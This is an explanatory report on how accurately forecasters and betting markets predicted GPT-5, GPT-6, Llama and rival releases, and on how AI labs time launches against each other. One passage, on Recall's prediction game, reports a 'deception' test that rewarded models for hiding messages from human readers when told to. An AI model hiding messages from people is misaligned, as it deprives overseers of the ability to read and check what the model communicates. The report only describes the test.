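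## How well did people foresee GPT-5, Llama 3 and the models after them?

Most forecasters expected GPT-5 too early, and a small group in autumn 2025 expected GPT-6 too late. Both groups were typically off by six months to a year. Those who said GPT-5 would be much better than GPT-4 were right, but it still disappointed many people because OpenAI had already released most of the improvement under other names. Meta's Llama models almost matched the best models in 2024 but fell far behind in 2025.

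### When would GPT-5 arrive?

On 15 March 2023, the day after GPT-4 came out, H559 (2023), a user of the forecasting site Metaculus, asked its members *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* More than 1,200 people eventually answered.

Forecasters got the first year right. In April 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company wasn't training GPT-5 and "won't for some time". *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) noted that traders on the betting site Manifold lowered their odds within days. In May, the crowd at INFER, another forecasting platform, gave GPT-5 a 4% chance of release by the end of the year (Frick, 2023, *INFER forecasters*). INFER's successor, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, lists the final forecast as 2%. One member had looked at the gaps between earlier models and pointed out that GPT-4 had taken almost three years. The journalist Timothy Lee told Frick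 that GPT-5 might take two to three years, and it came out two years and three months later.

By the end of 2023, people expected GPT-5 sooner. Metaculus had tied its GPT-5 question to other events to see whether the answers were related. *When will GPT5 be announced?* (Metaculus, 2023) records a median date of 25 August 2024 for the version tied to a deepfake making major news, and 22 January 2025 for the version tied to a law limiting language models. The two versions closed a day apart but their medians differed by five months, so neither median was very reliable. The deepfake version also scored −3.1, on a scale where spreading the probability evenly over all the allowed dates scores zero.

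The press then reported an even earlier date. In March 2024, two anonymous sources told Business Insider that OpenAI planned to release GPT-5 that summer and had already shown it to some business customers, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5, reportedly coming this summer, is "materially better" than GPT-4*. The sources said the model was still in training. Altman was more cautious in an interview that month, saying OpenAI had "a lot of other important things to release first" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

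The sources may well have described the plan correctly. That December, the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had also expected the model around mid-2024. OpenAI had done at least two large training runs, each lasting months, and each time the model fell short of what its researchers wanted. People with excellent access to the company were wrong by about a year because nobody inside it knew that the training results would be disappointing.

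Bettors on the site Polymarket traded $1.4 million on which quarter of 2024 OpenAI would announce GPT-5 in, according to Accrue, a site that tracks such markets, but OpenAI didn't announce it that year. In September 2024, the odds in Manifold's *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model* were 43% for a release before February 2025 and 62% for one before March. By late December, the median on the main Metaculus question was 5 July 2025. In April 2025, the odds in Manifold's *Will GPT-5 be released before Jan 2026?* were 46% for a release before August and 70% for one before September, which made August the most likely month. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August.

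| Forecast made | By | Central date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | Metaculus, deepfake version | 25 Aug 2024 | 347 days early |
| End of 2023 | Metaculus, legislation version | 22 Jan 2025 | 197 days early |
| Mar 2024 | Business Insider's sources | summer 2024 | about a year early |
| Sep 2024 | Manifold | Feb 2025 | about six months early |
| Late Dec 2024 | Metaculus | 5 Jul 2025 | 33 days early |
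| Apr 2025 | Manifold | Aug 2025 | right month |
| Early Aug 2025 | Metaculus | 14 Aug 2025 | 7 days late |

The last row is a poor test of foresight, since the launch was only days away. A separate question, Metaculus' *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (2024), ended with a similar median of 12 August.

From March 2024 on, the central forecasts nearly always put GPT-5 three to six months away. Forecasters kept moving the date later, and they became accurate when the model really was that close. At the end of 2023, a much cruder method, assuming that the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 would repeat, would have had a smaller error than either Metaculus version. GPT-4 came 1,020 days after GPT-3, and adding another 1,020 days gives 28 December 2025, which is 143 days too late.

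### The name was part of the forecast

Predicting when GPT-5 would arrive partly meant predicting which model OpenAI would give that name. Wildeford passes on a rumour that OpenAI considered using it for o1, o3 and GPT-4.5 but decided against it each time. Wildeford thinks in hindsight that o1 should have been GPT-5, because it changed how models work as much as GPT-3 and GPT-4 had. If OpenAI had called o1 GPT-5, the release date would have been 12 September 2024, when o1-preview came out, and the Metaculus median of 25 August would have been 18 days off instead of 347.

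The September 2024 odds on Manifold imply a central date of about 10 February 2025 for GPT-5, and OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February. If Epoch AI is right that GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5, the traders predicted the release date quite well and missed only that OpenAI would give the model a lesser name. They still lost their bets because the rules required GPT-5 or a model that OpenAI clearly identified as the one everybody was waiting for.

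This makes it hard to say how bad the early forecasts were. They predicted fairly well when OpenAI would next make a large advance, but a company that had postponed a purchase until "GPT-5" would have waited a year longer than planned.

### Would it be much better than GPT-4?

In October 2023, Microsoft founder Bill Gates told the German newspaper Handelsblatt that there were many reasons to think GPT technology had reached a plateau, according to The Decoder's *Bill Gates does not expect GPT-5 to be much better than GPT-4*. He acknowledged that many good people at OpenAI disagreed and that they could be right.

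Altman took the opposite view in spring 2024, telling an audience at Stanford that GPT-5 would be "a lot smarter than GPT-4" and GPT-6 a lot smarter than GPT-5, The Decoder reported. He claimed "a high degree of scientific certainty" for the GPT-5 prediction, according to Tom's Guide.

Altman was right, as GPT-5 scored about 24 points higher than GPT-4 on the ECI. Gates was partly right, because bigger pretraining runs were giving smaller returns than before and the largest gains came from training models to reason. But "plateau" was too strong, since even GPT-4.5, which was not a reasoning model, scored about 11 points above GPT-4.

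When OpenAI launched GPT-5, Altman said that using it felt like talking to "a PhD-level expert in any topic", Fortune reported. OpenAI's own results probably don't support that description. *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reports that the model did as well as experts or better in roughly half the cases, on tasks from more than 40 occupations, so it did worse than them in the rest. OpenAI also ran these tests at high reasoning effort, which it described as the upper bound of what a ChatGPT user might experience.

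### Why GPT-5 disappointed people and still came first

On the day GPT-5 launched, the computer scientist John Licato said it should have been called "GPT-4.2". He told Krietzberg, in *Slaughterhouse GPT-5*, that it would be better than its predecessors but was disappointing compared with what people expect from a big version number. David Bader, another computer scientist, said that improvements were slowing down.

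The slowdown is hard to find in the data. Epoch AI compared the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and found large gains in both. METR's time horizon grew 36-fold in the earlier step and 25-fold in the later one, but the later step took less time. On average, the time horizon doubled every 197 days in the earlier step and every 189 days in the later one.

Epoch's benchmark comparison is weaker evidence than the time horizons. For each period, Epoch picked often-cited tests that the older model did badly on, and a new model will usually look good on such tests. But on some tests Epoch had to use a later, improved GPT-4 as the starting point, which makes the gain look smaller than it was.

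The better explanation is that people compared GPT-5 with the model they had been using the week before. GPT-4 started 13 points above GPT-3.5, but GPT-5 was only 2.5 points above the previous record, which OpenAI had set two months earlier with o3-pro. Customers had therefore already received about nine-tenths of the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 through GPT-4o, o1, o3 and their rivals.

A model can take first place with a small improvement if the previous leader is close. GPT-5 led the ECI for 61 days and had a slight lead on Arena, though it did not lead on every test. According to Wildeford, it scored below Claude Opus 4.1 when Epoch AI tested both on fixing software bugs, and it did not beat Grok 4 on ARC-AGI's puzzles. A composite index can rank a model first for being strong on most tests, whereas the people who called GPT-5 a letdown were often looking for something only it could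 do.

Disappointment with GPT-5 also depended on who was judging. Wildeford estimates that about 98% of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users paid nothing. Most of them had never used o3, so GPT-5 was a much bigger change for them than for the researchers and journalists who reviewed it. But free users apparently didn't get the model's extended reasoning, so they got less of the improvement than the index scores suggest.

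### What Wildeford and Greenblatt concluded

Wildeford forecast that GPT-5's time horizon would be 2 hours and 54 minutes, with a 90% range of 1.4 to 4.4 hours. METR measured 2 hours and 17 minutes, and Wildeford published that result next to the forecast. The error equals a little over two months of progress at the usual rate, which is good for a forecast of a single model. Wildeford concluded that GPT-5 was exactly on trend and disappointing only to people with unrealistic hopes, and kept 2033 as the median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI).

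Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, looked at much the same numbers and did change a forecast. Greenblatt had thought that companies might scale up reinforcement learning so successfully in 2025 that the time horizon would reach eight hours by August. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) reports that the horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024, but without a very large jump. Greenblatt cut the probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and the probability for 2033 from 50% to 45%.

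The two readings are compatible. Wildeford had expected the trend to continue, so a model on the trend didn't change his view. Greenblatt had given some weight to much faster progress in 2025 and stopped doing so when it didn't happen. Both treated the lack of a leap as evidence against very rapid gains from reinforcement learning.

One reader objected that Greenblatt was inferring too much from a single release, since OpenAI might have wanted a small, cheap model more than an impressive one. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, so GPT-5 was a poor test of what the company could do with all its resources.

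Later measurements also suggest that Greenblatt became too cautious. He expected the horizon to double about every 170 days over the next two years. At that rate, it would have grown from GPT-5's 2 hours and 17 minutes to about 4.8 hours by 5 February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated that model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a very wide range that started at 5.3 hours.

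### 7.8 million predictions about GPT-5

Recall, which runs competitions between AI models, held a prediction game before GPT-5 launched. Players saw GPT-5 paired with one of 50 other models and picked the one they thought would do better at a particular skill. The eight skills included JavaScript coding, summarising documents, persuasion, refusing harmful requests and obeying an instruction not to use em dashes. Recall then tested the models. Recall's *Model Arena* (2025) reports that 158,175 people made 7.8 million predictions, of which 65.9% were correct. Players picked GPT-5 in 72.4% of the match-ups, and it won 65.8%.

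Nearly all of the gap between GPT-5's expected win rate (72.4%) and its actual one (65.8%) comes from one skill, deception. Recall's results page, *When 159,973 Humans Predicted AI's Future*, instead calls the gap "systematic overestimation across domains". In the deception test, models scored higher if they were more willing to hide messages from human readers when told to. Players picked GPT-5 in 72% of those match-ups, but it won only 24.4%. If each skill had an equal number of predictions, the other seven together had an expected win rate of 72.5% and an actual one of 71.7%.

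It's also odd to count the deception result as a disappointment, since most people would prefer the model that deceives less. The players seem to have assumed that a more capable model would be more deceptive, but that mistake has little to do with how good they thought GPT-5 would be.

The crowd's predictions were 65.9% accurate overall, about the same as the 65.8% that someone who knew nothing about AI would have scored by picking GPT-5 in every match-up. The crowd was more accurate on some skills, such as ethics (82.1%) and avoiding harm (79.3%), but Recall doesn't compare these figures with what always picking GPT-5 would have scored on each skill.

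Calling 72.4% an "expected win rate" is also a problem because players could only pick a winner, not say how sure they were. If every player thought GPT-5 had a 60% chance of winning each match-up, they would sensibly pick it every time, and Recall would report an expected win rate of 100%. The share of picks therefore can't show whether people were overconfident.

Recall reports a margin of error of only ±0.3 percentage points for the actual win rate. That is far too narrow as a guide to GPT-5's general strength, because the results rest on one model's performance in eight tests, however many people played. Recall's own community devised the tests, the players chose to take part, and Recall uses the result to argue for a reputation system like the one it offers. The study is a decent record of what many enthusiasts assumed, but it is weak evidence of how well crowds predict the next model.

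### Llama 3 met its target late, and Llama 4 missed

Meta's hopes for Llama 3 became public more or less by accident in August 2023, when Jason Wei, then a researcher at OpenAI, posted a conversation overheard at a Meta event. Somebody in it said the plan was for Llama 3 to be as good as GPT-4. People took this as a promise or a warning, depending on whether they wanted powerful models that anyone could download or worried about misuse.

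In April 2024, Meta released Llama 3 in two sizes, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and neither passed GPT-4 on the ECI. Meta released a version with 405 billion parameters as part of Llama 3.1 on 23 July, 16 months after GPT-4, and that version did pass it. The plan had succeeded, but by then GPT-4 was no longer the leading model.

On the day of that release, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter predicting that future Llama models would be the most advanced in the industry from 2025. The forecast was ambitious but plausible, because Meta was one point from the top and spending heavily on chips.

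When Llama 4 came out in April 2025, it was almost 12 points behind the best model, a gap equal to nearly ten months of progress. Since Llama 3.1, the record had risen by about 15 points, while Meta's best score had risen by about four. Meta had not joined the move to reasoning models. The launch also started the dispute over the special version Meta had submitted to Arena.

Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, was six points behind the leading model and regained about half the ground Meta had lost. A forecast that extended Meta's own trend after Llama 4 would have had the company falling further behind.

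Extending Meta's trend would have failed both times, even though the record on the ECI kept rising fairly steadily. Several companies are trying to set that record, so when one has a bad year, another usually sets it. A forecast about a single company should therefore have a much wider range than a forecast about the best model from any company.

### GPT-6 arrived sooner than a small crowd expected

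*When will OpenAI release GPT-6?* (exmateriae, 2025) opened on Metaculus two weeks after GPT-5's launch. By mid-October 2025, 16 people had answered, and their median date was 9 March 2027. A copy of the forecast on the page for *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (lbiii, 2024) shows that the middle half of the probability ran from 26 September 2026 to 15 December 2027. In November, with 17 forecasters, the median was 27 May 2027. A shift of 79 days with only one more forecaster is a good reason not to take the exact date seriously.

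OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, at first only to a limited set of organisations (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). It began to reach ChatGPT's Business and Pro customers a day later (Hall, 2026, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*). OpenAI dates "GPT-6 for everyone" to 7 October.

| Metaculus median | Compared with 3 Sep 2026 | Compared with 7 Oct 2026 |
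|---|---|---|
| 9 Mar 2027 (October 2025) | 187 days late | 153 days late |
| 27 May 2027 (November 2025) | 266 days late | 232 days late |

The release fell just outside the middle half of the October forecast if measured from 3 September, and just inside it if measured from 7 October. This was a minor miss, since a result in the earliest quarter should happen one time in four.

The forecasters probably relied on OpenAI's history, in which a new whole-numbered model took well over two years, though they expected a shorter gap this time. GPT-5 came out 877 days after GPT-4, and the same gap again would have put GPT-6's release on 1 January 2028, 16 months too late. The simple method that beat Metaculus on GPT-5 would have done far worse on GPT-6, because OpenAI had changed how it builds and names its models.

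Bettors came closer. In December 2025, Polymarket's odds of a GPT-6 launch by the end of June 2026 were 49%, according to Kubinec's *Prediction markets*. That implies a median date around the start of July, about two months too early. The bettors had one advantage over the Metaculus crowd of October, because they had seen OpenAI release GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 within a month of each other. By May 2026, the odds of a release before 1 June were 9% in Manifold's *Will OpenAI release a model referred to as "GPT-6"*, and the model wasn't released by then. OpenAI held Astra back for extra safety tests. Without that delay, the Polymarket forecast would have looked better and the Metaculus one worse.

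Because the launch was staggered, a bet with a deadline of 3 September could have paid out on Manifold but not on Polymarket. Manifold's rules required only commercial access for at least some users. Polymarket required a public release, and its rules, reproduced in Orrery's *Will GPT-6 be released by December 31, 2026?*, exclude a closed beta or any other private access.

Altman's other prediction from 2024, that GPT-6 would be a lot smarter than GPT-5, also came true. GPT-6 Astra scored 16 points higher than GPT-5 on the ECI, or 19 points higher after the index was recalculated, and the gap between their releases was less than half that between GPT-4 and GPT-5. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap". The company also said it surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, according to *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026). It was two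 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the ECI and tied with it on the Artificial Analysis index. Like GPT-5, it was a large improvement on the previous whole-numbered GPT model but a small one on the models customers could already buy.

### Betting on which company will lead

On Polymarket and Kalshi, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if something happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 74 cents therefore works as a forecast of about 74%. Both sites offer contracts on which company will have the "best AI model" on a given date, and both have settled them by checking which company leads Arena's leaderboard.

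These contracts forecast which company's model Arena's voters will like best, and that model may not be the most capable. Kubinec reports that in late December 2025, Polymarket traders gave Google a 74% chance of having the best model by this measure at the end of March 2026 and a 65% chance for the end of June. OpenAI had already retaken first place on the ECI with GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December.

The traders' 74% looks high for a forecast three months ahead when compared with the ECI record. From the end of February 2024 to the end of 2025, the company in first place on the ECI was also in first place 90 days later about 59% of the time, and in nearly all of those cases it was OpenAI. But the traders were betting on Arena, where Google's models had led for much of 2025, so they had some grounds for going above 59%.

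The price was probably a poor forecast. Orrery's copy of Polymarket's odds for the end of April 2026 has Anthropic at 88 cents and Google at one cent, so Google had clearly lost its lead on Arena by then. Google could still have been ahead on 31 March, since Anthropic didn't release Claude Opus 4.7 until 16 April, but Claude Opus 4.6, also a strong rival, had been out since early February.

Forecasters often score a prediction by squaring its distance from the outcome, which gives the Brier score. Zero is perfect, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The 74% forecast scores 0.07 if Google led at the end of March and 0.55 if it didn't. One result can't show that the price was wrong, because events with a 74% chance don't happen about a quarter of the time. A fair test would need dozens of such contracts, and many of their outcomes wouldn't be independent, since one strong release can decide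 several months in a row.

Some evidence suggests that traders react too strongly to the latest launch. Kubinec reports that the odds of xAI having the best model at the end of 2025 rose to 35% for two weeks in March, around the release of Grok 3. The odds of a Chinese model taking first place passed 40% after DeepSeek released R1, but were about 2% by December. The average Arena leader stays first for about 35 days, so taking the lead in March is weak evidence of who will be first in December.

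Kubinec also warns that many people who trade on these sites have no special knowledge. In the same month, Polymarket's odds that someone would buy Anthropic by the end of 2026 were 36%, and its odds for OpenAI were 29%, although very few companies could have afforded either. AI questions seem difficult even for serious forecasters. Astral Codex Ten cites an analysis in which Metaculus had a Brier score of 0.160 on AI questions, against 0.248 for a guess based on how often earlier questions came true. The forecasters beat the guess, but by less than they did on the average subject.

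### Suspicious bets before GPT-5.2

In December 2025, a group of users won a combined total of more than $10,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th. According to Kubinec's summary, the news site The Information reported suspicions that the winners had inside knowledge of OpenAI's plans.

Kubinec doubts it, asking why anyone would risk a job at one of the world's most valuable companies for a few thousand dollars. That's a fair point, though people have taken bigger risks for less, and an employee could have passed the date to a friend. Outsiders also had public evidence for the same bet. Altman had declared a "code red" after Google released Gemini 3 in November, so a quick answer from OpenAI was an obvious guess. A winning bet of this size is not enough to tell whether the bettor had inside information or guessed well.

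Some supporters of prediction markets welcome insider trading because it makes prices more accurate. Suppose public information justifies a price of 40 cents, meaning a 40% chance, and an employee who knows the launch date buys until the price reaches 90 cents. Everyone who looks at the price now has a better forecast, even though they don't know why it moved.

But insider betting makes earlier forecasts worse, because outsiders who expect to lose to insiders will bet less or stop, leaving fewer people with a reason to study the question months ahead. An insider with influence over a launch could also bet on a date and then push for it, so the market would partly determine the date it was meant to predict. Contracts on the leader have a similar problem, since companies can test unreleased models on Arena and see how voters respond before anyone else does.

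Google and Anthropic have tried to use inside knowledge without these problems. According to Kubinec, both run internal markets where employees bet play money on things like when a team will finish a project. The forecasts stay inside the company, so customers and governments can't use them.

Inside knowledge is most reliable shortly before a launch. In December 2025, an OpenAI employee could have known the date of GPT-5.2 days in advance, but in early 2024, people close to the company expected GPT-5 about a year too soon. A sudden jump in a market price may reveal next week's launch, which helps a journalist or a trader but is of little use to a company that has to sign a yearly contract or a government that needs months to prepare.

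## How do companies change their plans when a rival's model is expected?

Companies rarely have time to build a new model in response to a rival's, because training takes months. They can move the launch of a model that is nearly ready, announce one early, price it lower, or shift staff and computing power from other projects. OpenAI shifted staff in December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place. It is harder to show that companies time their launches to respond to each other, because they now release so many models that some will come out on the same day by chance.

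### Why followers keep racing

Economists have studied such races since the early 1980s, mostly using patents as the example. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues asked when a firm that is behind should give up. In their simplest model, two firms look for the same invention, and a firm's chance of finding it grows with the time it has spent on research. Neither firm can speed up to overtake the other, and each expects to lose money if neither drops out.

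Suppose firm A starts a month before firm B, and a firm needs three years' experience before it can expect to break even while a rival is still in the race. If both carry on, A reaches that point first and then has no reason to quit. B, still a month short, has to drop out after paying for almost three years of research. B can work this out in advance, so it quits at the start, and A wins because of its one-month lead.

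This result holds only if B has no way to get ahead. When Fudenberg and colleagues split the research into two stages, B could finish the first stage early by luck and become the favourite. B could also overtake A if A learned of B's progress only after a delay. In these versions, firms compete hard while they are close, and a follower gives up only if it falls too far behind.

Frontier AI is much closer to the race models that allow overtaking than to the simplest one. A new training method can put a follower in front, as reasoning did for OpenAI in September 2024, when Anthropic was leading. A company can also train a model for months without its rivals knowing how good it is. And because the race doesn't end with one prize, a company that loses first place can win it back three months later. The simplest race model would fit better if a leader could use its own AI to speed up research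 so much that nobody could pass it.

Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, predicted that the leader in a race tries harder than the follower, and that both try harder as the gap narrows. *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* tested this in a laboratory and found only limited support. Leaders didn't invest more than followers who were reasonably close, and the size of the gap mostly didn't affect investment as predicted. Meta doesn't fit the theory well either, because it hired researchers from its competitors after Llama 4 had left it far behind, when the theory predicts that a follower would try less hard.

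Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, modelled a release race using sales data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from nearly every company. They estimate that getting about three and a half months ahead of equally strong rivals would raise a company's market share from 27% to 46%, while falling equally far behind would lower it to 14%. Because a company gains more share by getting ahead than it loses by falling behind, it does better by jumping ahead, or by saving its money for a while, than by always staying level.

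In one model of this competition, two identical companies decide each month whether to pay for a new release or let their current AI model age. If a release costs 0.4% to 0.8% of annual revenue, each company releases four to six times a year, one or two months after its rival, and they never release in the same month. At costs between 1% and 3%, the model has no stable pattern of this kind. Its prediction of alternating leads matches OpenAI and Anthropic in the second half of 2026 fairly well, but the two often launch much closer together than the model predicts.

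### Announcing a model before it is ready

A company can also try to influence customers and rivals before it has anything to sell. In *Installed Base and Compatibility*, Farrell and Saloner (1986) studied products that become more useful as more people use compatible ones. The first people to switch to a new standard suffer most from being incompatible with everyone else, so a market can stick with an old product for too long. Announcing the new product early can persuade some buyers to wait for it, which gives it more users at launch.

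Waiting makes sense only if switching later would be expensive. Suppose a firm gets $10,000 a month in value from model A, which is available now, and would get $14,000 a month from model B, which is due in two months. Its options for the next year are:

- use A all year: 12 × $10,000 = $120,000
- wait for B: 10 × $14,000 = $140,000
- use A for two months and then B: $20,000 + $140,000 = $160,000, minus the cost of switching

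The firm should wait only if switching would cost more than $20,000. If switching costs less, B's maker gains nothing by asking it to wait. The firm also shouldn't wait if B is announced too early. If B were four months away, waiting would bring in only $112,000, less than the firm would make by using A all year.

A preannouncement can also reduce a company's own sales, because customers may put off buying its current product. *Vaporware* (2008) examines this trade-off for misleading preannouncements, which the software industry calls vaporware, and concludes that they are profitable only for a firm with a small market share and a new product much better than its old one. Such a firm has few sales of its own to lose and can lead many of its rivals' customers to wait. The more common view was that dominant firms use vaporware to keep competitors out.

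*Vaporware as a Means of Entry Deterrence* (Haan, 2003) shows how an established firm could sometimes keep a potential competitor out of a market by falsely claiming to have a new version of its product. This can work because the competitor can't tell whether the claim is true. Consumers can lose even when it is true. But a firm can't bluff indefinitely. *Software Preannouncements and Their Impact on Customers' Perceptions and Vendor Reputation* (Hoxmeier, 2000) describes how vendors must balance informing the market against the consequences of broken promises.

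### From Bard to Grok 5

Google's response to ChatGPT is one of the clearest cases of a company changing its plans because of a rival. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google already had a conversational model, LaMDA, but hadn't made it into a public chatbot. Within weeks, Google's management reportedly declared a "code red". On 6 February 2023, Google announced the chatbot Bard, one day before Microsoft presented a version of Bing that used OpenAI's technology. Google had shown LaMDA almost two years earlier, so ChatGPT is the obvious explanation for the hurry. In its haste, Google released a first advertisement in which Bard made a factual mistake about a space telescope, and the stock market value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion in a day.

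OpenAI likely timed its GPT-4o launch in May 2024 to come just before Google's developer conference. The evidence is mainly the dates. Google had announced about two months in advance that the conference would begin on 14 May, and it was widely expected to show new Gemini models there. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May. A working day picked at random from that quarter would have had only about a one in 65 chance of being the day before the conference. The timing doesn't show that OpenAI built GPT-4o any faster. Part of the launch was also a preannouncement, because OpenAI demonstrated a voice mode that most paying customers didn't get until September.

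DeepSeek's R1 surprised Meta in January 2025, while Meta was preparing Llama 4. Meta reportedly set up four "war rooms" of engineers to study how DeepSeek had made its models so cheaply. Mark Zuckerberg told investors that month that Meta hoped to adopt some of DeepSeek's advances. DeepSeek almost certainly prompted this work, but it's much less clear that it changed Llama 4, which came out 75 days after R1 and scored lower on the ECI.

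A release that was already planned can easily look like a response to a rival's model, as OpenAI's o3-mini did after R1. Three days before R1 came out, Sam Altman said that o3-mini would be ready in about two weeks. A week after R1's release, he wrote that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. The company released o3-mini on 31 January, which was on the original schedule.

In the "code red" of December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, Altman delayed several projects to put more staff and computing power into ChatGPT (Fortune, 2025). According to The American Bazaar, his memo also promised a new reasoning model the following week that beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's internal tests. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, but the code red may not have prompted that release, since the model in the memo had already been tested.

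Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release of GPT-5.2 but wasn't the reason for its timing. She said the company had been working on the model "for many months". VentureBeat reported that Max Schwarzer, who led post-training, also said OpenAI had planned the release for a long time. Both had an interest in denying that OpenAI had panicked, but the memo supports their account, because OpenAI could hardly have promised a model for the following week, with test results, unless it was almost finished.

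OpenAI may still have brought the GPT-5.2 launch forward by some days or weeks. It came 28 days after GPT-5.1, about half the company's usual gap. But a few months later, GPT-5.4 also came 28 days after GPT-5.3 Codex, so the short gap alone is weak evidence. Altman later said that Gemini 3 had affected ChatGPT less than feared and that he expected to end the code red in January, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*.

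On 10 November 2026, Elon Musk made the kind of preannouncement that economists describe. He said that xAI's unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5 and predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months, International Business Times UK reported. The prediction could persuade some customers to wait for Grok 5, but his remarks also gave them a reason not to buy Grok 4.8. xAI can take this risk more easily than OpenAI or Anthropic because it has fewer business customers to lose.

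Musk's target was also modest. The day before, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored five points higher than Opus 5.5 on the ECI. If the frontier keeps rising by about 15 points a year, Grok 5 could meet that target and still be about eight points behind the best model. Customers have reason to doubt the date, since Musk had promised Grok 5 by the end of 2025. There is no public evidence that another company changed its plans because of Musk's prediction.

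### How many same-day launches would happen by chance?

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.3 Codex minutes after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI launches new agentic coding model*). Both companies presented their models as useful for much more than coding (Oxford e-Research Centre, 2026). The timing may have been a coincidence, because both companies release models so often that some of their launches should coincide even if neither is responding to the other.

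OpenAI released seven flagships and Anthropic eight from 1 January to 18 November 2026, a period with 230 weekdays. If each company picked its days at random, the expected number of shared days would be:

7 × 8 / 230 = 0.24

This gives a 22% chance of at least one shared day. Adding Google and Meta, with four flagships each, raises the expected number of shared days to 0.83 and the chance of at least one to 57%. The chance of two or more is about 20%. There were actually at least two, including 9 July, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 both came out.

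However, companies don't choose their release days at random. According to Epoch AI's data, OpenAI released all eight of its flagships from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra on a Thursday. Three of Anthropic's seven flagships with known dates in 2026 also came out on a Thursday. If OpenAI used seven of the 46 Thursdays in the period, each of Anthropic's three Thursday releases had a 15% chance of sharing a date with an OpenAI release, and the chance of at least one match was about 40%. The shared date in February is therefore unremarkable, given how often both companies launch on Thursdays.

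The few minutes between the launches are harder to explain. If both companies launch at a random time within the same four hours of the day, two launches on the same day have a 12% chance of being within 15 minutes of each other. Multiplying that by the 40% gives about 5%. The chance would be higher if both companies usually launch at the same hour, and it's easy to find something improbable after the fact. Still, a company with a finished model can launch it within minutes of hearing that a rival is about to launch, which is a more plausible response than finishing a model early.

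Launches in the same week are more common. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) noted that GPT-5.5 came one week after Anthropic's latest model. At 2026 release rates, an Anthropic flagship has a 28% chance of launching within seven days of an OpenAI one, so chance alone would account for about two of the eight. At least three did so, in February, April and September, and chance would produce three or more about 39% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 may also have launched within a week of an OpenAI flagship, but some of the exact dates are uncertain. If both did, the total would be five, which would happen by chance only about 4% of the time.

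In July 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, while Moonshot released Kimi K3. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta together released an average of 2.2 flagships per 31 days in 2026. At that rate, they should release three or more in 38% of months, so three in July was not unusual.

A broader count makes coincidences look even more ordinary. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* covers releases by ten AI companies, including smaller and open-weight models. At one release every four days, about one working day in 20 would have two or more releases by chance, or roughly one day a month. About one month in ten would have 12 or more, against an average of about eight.

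Zhang and colleagues provide the best evidence for deliberate timing. They count 30 new models that were in the top tenth for capability when they appeared on OpenRouter between February 2024 and May 2026. Eight were Anthropic's, released a median of one week after a rival's model. Rivals released the other 22, about one every five weeks, so random timing would give a median of between three and four weeks.

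Eight releases are too few to settle the question. Chance would produce a median this short between 3% and 22% of the time, depending on how Zhang and colleagues rounded the weeks. Launches could also bunch together without companies reacting to each other, because companies avoid the end-of-year holidays and several may start training when the same new chips become available. A forecaster who hears that OpenAI is about to launch should perhaps raise the odds of an Anthropic launch that week, but not by much.

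### Why companies release new models instead of cutting prices

On OpenRouter, companies that can't match a rival's new model seldom cut the price of their own. Zhang and colleagues find that the list price of a closed model changes in fewer than 5% of months, and that when the price of a widely used model changes, it goes up about as often as down. Google raised the price of Gemini 2.5 Flash in July 2025 after customers had adopted it, and DeepSeek did the same with DeepSeek V4 Flash in August 2026. Their low launch prices resemble the temporary price cuts in Farrell and Saloner's model, which can keep a competitor out permanently, but there is no evidence that these launch prices kept any competitor out.

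Buyers care so much about capability that price cuts can't compensate for a lagging model for long. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an unchanged model loses about a fifth of its market share every month as the frontier advances. To keep its share through price alone, its maker would have to cut the price by 12% to 29% each month, depending on how sensitive buyers are to price.

Customers still get cheaper AI, but mostly by moving to new models. The price of a given level of quality on OpenRouter fell by about 71% a year. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, was better than GPT-6 Astra and 20% cheaper. OpenAI may have lowered the price because Claude Fable 5.2 had undercut GPT-6 Astra by the same percentage about a week earlier, but falling costs could explain it equally well.

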